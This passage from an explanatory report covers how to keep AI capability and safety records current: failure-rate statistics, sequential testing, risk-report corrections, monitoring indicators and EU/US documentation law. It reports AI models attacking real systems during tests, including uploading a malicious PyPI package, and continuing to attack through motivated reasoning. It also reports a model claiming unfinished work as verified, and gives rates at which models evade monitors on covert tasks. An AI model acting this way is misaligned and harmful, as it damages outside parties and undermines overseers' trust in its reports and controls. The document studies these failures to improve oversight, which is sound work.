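(1 + w · old failures + new failures) / (2 + w · old trials + new trials)

The estimate is 1.0% if the owner ignores the old version (w = 0) and 3.5% if the owner treats the two versions as the same agent (w = 1). The weight of one fifth is a judgment about how much the new version resembles the old one, and it can't be calculated from a formula.

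The new version passed all 100 tests, which would happen only about 2% of the time if it still had a 3.7% failure rate. It is probably better than the old version, so one fifth may be too much weight for the old results. But an owner who picks the weight after seeing the results can pick one that makes the system look good. It is safer to choose the weight beforehand from what changed, with a high weight for a reworded instruction and a low one for a different model, and to publish the estimates for w = 0 and w = 1 too. An owner with several past versions can also check how well each one's failure rate predicted the next.

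### Field reports and pooling

The 1,000 real orders count as 1,000 trials only if somebody checked them all. Usually the owner hears about a failure because a customer complained, but a customer who gets an extra box free may not complain. Some customers will also blame the agent for their own typing errors. To estimate what the complaints miss, the owner can check a random sample of the 960 orders that nobody complained about. If a sample of 100 contains two errors, all 960 probably contain about 19, and the failure rate in the field is nearer 6% than 4%.

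The next question is whether to combine the field results with the tests. The agent failed on 2% of test orders and 4% of real ones. If the true rates were the same, the tests would contain four or fewer of the 44 failures about 12% of the time, so chance could explain the gap. But the owner should look at the failures themselves before combining the numbers. Suppose 90 of the real orders were photographs of handwritten lists and the agent got 30 of those wrong, while it got only 10 of the 910 typed orders wrong. If the tests used only typed orders, the results are:

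| Kind of order | Failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, from tests and the field | 14 of 1,110 | 1.3% |
| Photographed | 30 of 90 | 34% |
| All combined | 44 of 1,200 | 3.7% |

The combined rate doesn't accurately describe either typed orders or photographs. The owner should narrow the claim to typed orders, which now have better evidence than they did after the tests, and list photographs as a known weakness. Otherwise, a customer who mostly sends photographs would expect one failure in 27 orders and get one in three.

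### Retesting until the agent passes

Suppose a team releases an agent once it completes 20 test orders without a failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing. If the team repeats the test each time the agent fails it, the agent has an 89% chance of passing within five attempts. A record that reports only the last attempt, "20 of 20", would be true but misleading.

A rerun can be legitimate, for example if the network went down. The team should define in advance which faults cancel a run, and should log the cancelled runs too.

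Sequential methods let a team keep testing and look at the results whenever it likes without this problem. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The team names an acceptable failure rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 5%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

- after a success, multiply by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04
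- after a failure, multiply by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2

The agent passes when the score reaches 20. If its true failure rate is 5% or more, its chance of ever passing is at most 1 in 20, however long the team keeps testing. An agent that never fails passes after 73 runs, and each failure means it needs 39 more successes. A fixed-length test would need only 59 runs without a failure, so being able to stop at any time requires 14 extra runs.

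The guarantee holds only if every failure stays in the score. A team that resets the score to 1 after a bad day is again retesting until it passes. Resetting makes sense if the team has changed the agent, but every new version is another chance to pass by luck. The team can allow for this by setting the pass mark at 40 for the first version and doubling it for each later one. Since 1/40 + 1/80 + 1/160 and so on never exceeds 1/20, the overall chance of passing a bad version stays below 5%. With no failures, the first three versions would need 90, 107 and 124 runs, and this increase also discourages cosmetic changes. The runs must be independent, so the team needs new orders instead of repeating the same 20.

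### One failure against a claim of "never"

If the order agent makes one more mistake, its estimated failure rate rises only from 3.74% to 3.82%. But if the record also states that the agent never places an order above €10,000 without approval, and the mistake was an unapproved order for €60,000, that claim is now false.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three incidents comprising six of the roughly 141,000 runs it had searched, or about 0.004%. The tests ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Although the rate was low, anyone who had written that a model "never attacks systems outside the exercise" would have had to withdraw the claim.

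More tests can't restore a claim that a failure never happens, because even 10,000 runs without a failure leave a failure rate of 0.03% possible. The owner can replace the claim with a rate, or add a control that makes the failure impossible and write a claim about the control. For example, the order system could reject any order above €10,000 that lacks an approval code, and an engineer could inspect that rule. The record should also list the worst failures separately from the rate.

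### Corrections and reassessments

A correction fixes a record that misstated what its authors had found or concluded, while a reassessment changes the conclusion itself. Either can change just one word of the record, as both do in Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk, the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave almost the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Later documents changed it as follows:

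| Date (2026) | Document | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview card | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Reassessment within the same label |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, summary | Low | Mistake |
| 25 June | The same card | Very low | Correction |
| 14 August | Risk Report on all models | Low | Reassessment |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Low | Carried over from the Risk Report |

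For 16 days, the summary of the June card contradicted Section 2.4 of the same card. Anthropic then changed the summary's risk rating from "low" to "very low" and explained in the changelog that it did so to match that section. Readers could check this reason against the card, whereas quietly softening a risk rating would arouse suspicion. A month later, Anthropic used the corrected rating when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5.

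Without the changelog, someone who compared the uncorrected June summary with the September card would find "low" in both and conclude that nothing had changed, although Anthropic had raised its rating in between.

Anthropic said it raised the rating in August because it was less certain after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, though its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The incidents were also new evidence about how much Anthropic's tests and monitoring miss, so The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the increase as a response to uncertainty, not new evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the company noticed the open internet connection only after events at OpenAI had prompted a search. When a method turns out to miss serious failures, the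 owner should be less confident in every conclusion that relies on it. Mowshowitz disputes several of Anthropic's arguments but agrees that the uncertainty alone rules out "very low".

The Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July, two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. Taking later events into account was sensible, but readers then need both the cut-off date for the systematic evidence and the date of the latest evidence that affected the rating.

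Confidence can fall even when a rating stays the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage from the August report in which Anthropic is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register improvements. A record with separate fields for the conclusion and the confidence in it would show this kind of change.

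Some corrections change the evidence for a conclusion but not the conclusion itself. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Two days later, it changed a supplement to that card, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it. The changelog entry lists this change alongside the addition of page numbers, but a narrower test is weaker evidence, so someone should recheck the conclusions that rely on it. Changelogs would be more useful if they marked which entries affect a claim and whether the author has rechecked that claim.

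### Keeping a safety argument current

A failure rate can be updated with a formula, but a long argument needs a different method. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report is 186 pages long. Between reports, each new model's system card describes how that model changes the latest assessment.

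The Mythos 5.1 card goes through the August argument claim by claim. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to act without being noticed. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task despite a monitor, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also started using a stronger model as the monitor. Mythos Preview went undetected in 15% of attempts against the monitor used at the time, while Mythos 5.1 went undetected against the new monitor in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker.

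Comparing each model with the monitor in use at the time is reasonable, because that is the monitor the model would have to evade. It also helps that Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with a model from April and not just with its latest release, since a series of small increases could otherwise go unnoticed. But one of the two figures got worse, and Anthropic didn't state in the update how high it would have to go for the claim to fail.

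Anthropic made a different kind of change to two supporting claims about its alignment tests. The evidence for them was somewhat weaker because staff had spent less time using Mythos 5.1 than they had with Mythos 5 by August. Anthropic judged that the main claims had enough other support. A reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute, which would be much harder if Anthropic had written only that the overall risk remained low.

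A dynamic safety case goes further by connecting claims to monitoring data, so that the owner doesn't have to wait for the next release or report. Engineers call a measure that tests whether a claim still holds a safety performance indicator. Here are three invented ones for the order agent:

| Claim | Indicator | When to review the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staff catch wrong orders before dispatch | Planted errors that staff catch each month | Fewer than 16 of 20 |
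| Nearly all orders are typed | Share of orders that arrive as photographs | Above 1% |
| The agent fails on at most 5% of typed orders | Errors in a random sample of 400 orders every four weeks | 12 or more |

If the agent still fails 1.3% of the time, the last indicator raises a false alarm in about 1% of four-week periods. If the failure rate rises to 5%, it raises an alarm in about 98%. An alarm is a reason for the owner to review the claim and every conclusion that relies on it, but it doesn't prove the claim is false. Software can find those conclusions if the argument is stored as linked records, as Zhao proposes.

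Monitoring is the weak point because it can miss serious incidents. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents in its security tests. They missed the worst of the three main ones, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. An indicator that counted this monitor's alerts would have stayed at zero, so the owner needs to test the monitor with planted failures too. Anthropic's other monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught this behaviour reliably.

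### Reports from outsiders

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on research automation. Anthropic had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating.

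METR nevertheless agreed with the rating, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The claim can then stay, but the record should cite the better evidence and no longer rely on the survey. METR also published two versions of its review, the first covering the report as it was received and the second covering the report with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the first version, because without it, readers of a corrected report could not know what the reviewers had found.

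Outside reviews can also uncover evidence that the developer missed. While Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR's investigation of the security incidents, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of such cases. This estimate also assumes that the four are typical and that the search wasn't designed around them.

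Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than the facts did. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gave recklessness and motivated reasoning as likely causes alongside the faulty setup. Anthropic later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs. A log should therefore record what happened separately from why it happened, so that a new explanation doesn't overwrite the facts.

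Most outside reports will come from ordinary users and be much shorter. A useful report gives the product and version, the settings, the input, the output and how many times the user tried. The owner can then assign a public status, such as received, reproduced, not reproduced, disputed or fixed. "Not reproduced" is weak evidence that the user was wrong. If an agent fails on a particular order 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five reruns will all succeed. The owner can also honestly leave a report at "received" for a while. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident when it published its assessment of the other four.

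If the fault is in a shared model, the owner should pass the report to the model's developer, because other customers may have the same problem. If publishing the details would help attackers, the record can show only that a report exists and which claim it affects, with the details withheld until a fix is ready.

### Addenda, changelogs and archives

OpenAI often publishes a new document when a model changes, instead of rewriting the old card. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published the test results on 27 October in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An addendum leaves the original intact, so a reader can compare the model before and after the change. But people outside the company had to wait 24 days for this addendum, and someone who opens only the original card may never learn that it exists.

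Updates can also spread a record across several documents. OpenAI described GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its list of safety documents now also includes an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum on Luna dated 29 October. A buyer has to read all three to work out which results are current.

OpenAI also edits existing cards. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The changelog entry gives this reason but omits both the old and new scores. A clinic that had relied on the old scores would need a saved copy of the earlier card to tell whether the change was large enough to matter. A better entry would take one line, such as "HealthBench: 61.2 changed to 58.7; earlier runs used the wrong settings" (invented figures).

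Readers need both a single current record with a changelog and a frozen copy of every earlier version at a permanent address. The frozen copies also protect buyers in a dispute, because the version that counts is the one the supplier had published on the day the buyer signed the contract. Whatever deadline the law sets, the owner should update the record no later than the product, since users are exposed to the change immediately.

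Outsiders can keep archives if developers don't. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated versions of public documents and describes the differences. It detected that OpenAI changed its page for the GPT-5.5 card between 2 and 4 September, replacing two links to other safety publications with a link to its overview of Astra. A person still has to work out whether such a change affects any claim.

The template for the record also needs revising. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) proposes regularly comparing official templates with the documentation developers actually write. Bajcsy and Keyrouz collected about 1.58 million documentation files from Hugging Face, where roughly a third of the 2.3 million models had none. This comparison could show when many developers have started to report something the template lacks. But common practice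 is a poor guide to what a template can drop. Liang and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face often leave the evaluation and limitations sections empty, and those are the sections an owner most needs to revise when a model fails.

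## What the law requires records to say and when they must change

The invoice reader's supplier could leave the "Known failures" row blank without breaking the EU's AI Act or the new American state laws on AI. Those laws mainly cover developers of general-purpose models and of systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and medical care. Other suppliers may have to give their customers accurate information under ordinary contract and advertising law, but the AI laws don't specify the contents of their records.

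### The EU's four main documents

The AI Act divides documentation duties between developers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. A provider puts a system on the market or builds one for its own use, and a deployer is the organisation that uses the system. High-risk systems include many medical devices, and software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

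| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it must cover on abilities and limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's technical file | Model developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Testing process and evaluation results | August 2025 |
| Information for firms building on the model | Model developer | Those firms | Enough for a good understanding of capabilities and limitations | August 2025 |
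| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Tested accuracy, what can affect it, foreseeable risks, planned changes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| System's technical file | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and official assessors | Test methods, signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups, changes over time | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The current law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to include a model's evaluation results in their file for authorities. Firms that build on the model are entitled to a separate document, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents. The list includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, input formats and the data used to test it, but not its success rates or known failures. A developer that supplied only the listed items might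 still break the law, because it's hard to understand a model's limitations without any results. But a customer would have to argue that point, whereas omitting a listed item would be an obvious breach.

The public has no right to see either document. Developers must publish only a summary of the training content. Developers of most open-source models don't have to produce either document, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

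Developers must keep both documents up to date, but the article sets no deadline. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice fill in a standard documentation form, update it whenever something relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models* adds that they have 14 days to answer a request from a firm building on the model. This deadline applies only if the firm asks, and the firm may not know that anything has changed.

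For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and the measures against them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the report must specify how the developer intends the model to behave, so the office can compare intentions with test results. Signatories update the report when something materially undermines their argument that the risk is acceptable, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. They also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. But this part of the Code covers models, and *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) expressly excludes AI systems, so a Model Report doesn't record what a bank's or hospital's workflow can do.

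The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

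### Postponed rules for high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring a competency record, but they don't apply yet. Amendments described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two start dates for the rules: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites reasons including late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

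The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the result. If the invoice reader were a high-risk system, its supplier would have to mention credit notes. "When appropriate", providers must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data.

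The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the technical file to include dated and signed test reports, the version's relation to earlier versions, and a description of why the performance metrics suit the system. A supplier that advertised 99.4% accuracy by counting fields instead of invoices would have to defend that choice to an authority. Deployers would see only the instructions, so they would depend on the authority to challenge the metric.

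A system already on the market when these rules start comes under them only after a significant change to its design, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm could therefore put a lending system into service in November 2027 and not have to produce this paperwork until it significantly changed the system's design. This spares firms from documenting old products from scratch, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improving those products.

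### What counts as a substantial modification

A provider must use a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

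Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also assesses current staff for promotion, using performance reviews and a new video-analysis feature | Probably, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
| It uses the software for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the purpose is similar but more people are affected |
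| It retrains the software on the past year's applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| It changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risk can change although the code doesn't |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

Whether a change requires a new assessment often depends on how broadly the provider wrote its first one. A provider that planned for monthly retraining, and showed that accuracy would stay between 95% and 98%, could retrain without a new assessment as long as accuracy stayed in that range. A fall to 93% would be outside the plan. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose how much reassessment they and their customers will face later. But a broad plan is reliable only if its tests are, and an authority should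 be wary of one that permits "any newer model" without specifying what that model has to achieve.

If a customer makes the substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* now requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The July amendments added this list and made refusal punishable by a fine. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier of a general-purpose assistant could avoid the duty by putting that in its terms of service.

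General-purpose assistants cause a further problem because they have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. A company that uses one to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. The company's status is much less clear if it buys the assistant for general office work and its personnel staff start asking it to compare candidates. Treating the company as a provider would protect the candidates, but it could turn thousands of ordinary customers into providers because a few of their employees used an assistant this way.

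A separate test decides whether a customer who retrains a general-purpose model becomes its developer in law. The threshold, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is a third of the computation used to train the original. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes will use a tiny fraction of that, so it doesn't become the developer. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because a small amount of training can remove a safeguard or introduce a systematic error.

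### When an approved update changes another system

Schnurr also describes a hospital that connects AI systems from different vendors. One gives each patient a risk score before surgery. Another uses that score when it recommends doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser limits for low-risk patients to avoid needless alarms.

The vendor of the risk score then retrains its model on a larger, more recent group of patients. The score becomes more accurate for elderly people, and the vendor had planned the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the dosing and alarm systems were tested with the old scores. If a patient who used to count as high-risk now counts as low-risk, the unchanged ward alarm allows a greater deterioration before it sounds.

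The hospital's workflow may therefore become more dangerous without any single system undergoing a substantial modification. Schnurr finds no clear rule on where the modification lies in such a case or who is responsible for it. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the vendors until August 2028, but Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to document their devices and monitor them after sale.

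### Approving updates in advance

American regulators have developed the idea of a planned change further. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. With a "predetermined change control plan", it can get approval for specified future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices is final, but its guidance on managing those devices throughout their life is still a draft.

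Suppose the vendor of the surgical risk score wants to retrain it every year. The procedure works like this:

1. The vendor describes each planned change precisely, such as "retrain once a year on new patients from the same kinds of hospital".
2. It writes a protocol that covers how it will collect the data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The pass marks are part of the protocol. For example, the new version must identify at least 85% of major complications in 1,000 new cases and do no worse than the old version for patients over 80.
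3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might affect one another.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. Each year the vendor follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the vendor can release it without a new application, and it documents the results and informs users. If the version fails, the plan doesn't permit its release.

A change outside a device's plan, such as using its score for children when the FDA authorised it for adults, generally needs a new application. Selling the changed device without a required application can break federal law.

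This procedure solves a problem that Anthropic's biology tests left open, because someone outside the company knows the pass mark before the results exist. It also lets patients benefit from a better model sooner. Such a plan suits a device with one defined purpose, but it would be much harder to write for a general assistant whose next version may gain abilities that nobody listed. It also would not have prevented the problem on the hospital ward, where the update followed a plan and passed. To prevent that problem, the vendor of the risk score would also have needed to test its new scores in the other vendors' systems.

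### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before or when they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

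These reports are public, unlike the EU's model files. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified" or require the reports to include success rates or common failures in ordinary work. Anthropic's 319-page card includes the 16 cases in which a model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, but a developer could omit such cases and still comply, unless they were relevant to catastrophic risk.

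New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. An incident report may show that a claim in a model's record is false, but the duty to report the incident does not itself require the developer to correct the record.

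In Illinois, SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could show whether a company ran the tests it reported and followed its own procedures. A bank would learn much less from them about whether a model can read payslips, because these laws are about catastrophic risks.

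At the federal level, audits are voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which joined a White House accord in September, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have a common standard to audit against.

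### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance that banks had followed on "model risk", the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) states that the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators' model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply when they use these systems, and that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on AI. But those duties don't specify what a bank should record about an agent's abilities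 and limits, or when to test it again.

According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, even for models within its scope. But they may act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that detailed rules written for today's agents could soon be obsolete. Hsu, a former acting head of one of the three agencies, and colleagues emphasise that the exclusion leaves supervisors with no common vocabulary for comparing agents across banks, and that a serious incident could force them to respond hastily with crude rules.

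### One new model in a bank's loan workflow

A hypothetical bank uses a workflow of three agents to handle loan applications. One agent uses a language model to read payslips, another calculates a credit score with a conventional statistical model, and the third uses a language model to draft a decision for a loan officer. The bank moves the payslip agent to a newer model from the same developer. The new model makes fewer reading errors but, unlike the old one, counts annual bonuses as regular income. The credit score was designed for income without bonuses, so the workflow now recommends loans to some people who can't afford them.

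| Who | EU, once the high-risk rules apply | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Keeps its documentation current and supplies it to the bank; agrees in writing what help the bank will get | Publishes a transparency report if this is a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Bank, for the payslip agent | Updates the system's technical file; carries out a new conformity assessment if the change is substantial | Decides for itself what to record under its general duties |
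| Bank, for the credit score | Covers it in the same file, as part of the same system | Follows SR 26-2, which applies to conventional models |
| Bank, for the drafting agent | Covers it in the same file | Decides for itself what to record |

In December 2026, only the developer's duties under Article 53 apply in the EU. After December 2027, the bank will be both provider and deployer because it built the system for its own use. This won't apply if the workflow was in service before then and the new model doesn't count as a significant design change. The bank will also have to keep its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights up to date, a duty that Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes for systems that assess credit.

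The act can exempt preparatory work from the high-risk rules, but the bank seems to have a weak case for exempting the payslip agent on that ground. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines extend to linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines could still change, but this reading makes sense because an error by the payslip agent can decide who gets a loan.

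In the United States, SR 26-2 covers the credit score affected by the same error, but not the agent that caused it. A bank that follows the guidance should notice if the incomes going into the score have shifted. The developer's transparency report won't help with the agent either, because it doesn't have to cover payslips.

The gap widens if the bank buys the workflow from a vendor and the developer changes the model without renaming it. The developer has to update its documentation, but Schnurr notes that the AI Act says little about how firms should notify one another of changes. The vendor's contract with the developer must specify the information and help the vendor needs to comply with the act, and could require notice of every new version. Without such notice, the vendor may not know that its technical file is out of date, and the bank will keep relying on instructions that describe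 the old model.

If the bank replaces the model, it may become the provider, but the act doesn't seem to require it to tell the vendor. The vendor may then keep sending updates that it has tested only with the original model.

### Arguments for and against stricter duties

The simplest addition to the law would be a duty to notify customers before a model changes. Without notice, customers have to test for changes that the developer already knows about. If 1,000 firms each ran a $400 test every month to catch unannounced changes, they would spend $4.8 million a year. With a notification duty, they would still have to test after each notice, but they could run fewer tests in between.

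A short notice giving the new version, the date and any known changes in behaviour would let customers judge for themselves which changes matter. Developers can object that they release small changes constantly and that customers would ignore a stream of notices. They also have little idea how each customer uses the model, so they can't tell which changes matter to a bank. These are good reasons not to make developers monitor their customers, but they are less convincing as reasons not to require a short notice.

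Lowering the threshold for a new conformity assessment would be more burdensome. If the invoice reader were high-risk and every repair needed a full assessment, its supplier might leave the credit-note error in place for months. For this reason, Schnurr recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rules. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter duties but had no responsibility for its contents. The burden may be smaller than it first appears because, under the EU's general guide to product rules, firms needn't repeat tests on parts that a change doesn't affect.

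A high threshold can let small changes add up to a large one. If ten updates each lower a system's accuracy by half a percentage point, it ends up five points worse, although no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification. That seems better than treating every update as substantial, provided the check compares the system with the version that passed the original assessment.

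Neither change would settle who has to test a workflow made of several firms' systems. The bank can test its workflow because it runs all three agents. The hospital connected its vendors' systems, so it is the obvious party to test them together, but it may lack the staff, the test data or the vendors' permission. The AI Office can publish model contract terms for firms that supply parts of high-risk systems, and these could include notice of changes and help with joint tests. But the terms would be voluntary and would cover contracts between suppliers and providers, so a hospital that only deploys the systems would have to negotiate the same rights with each vendor.
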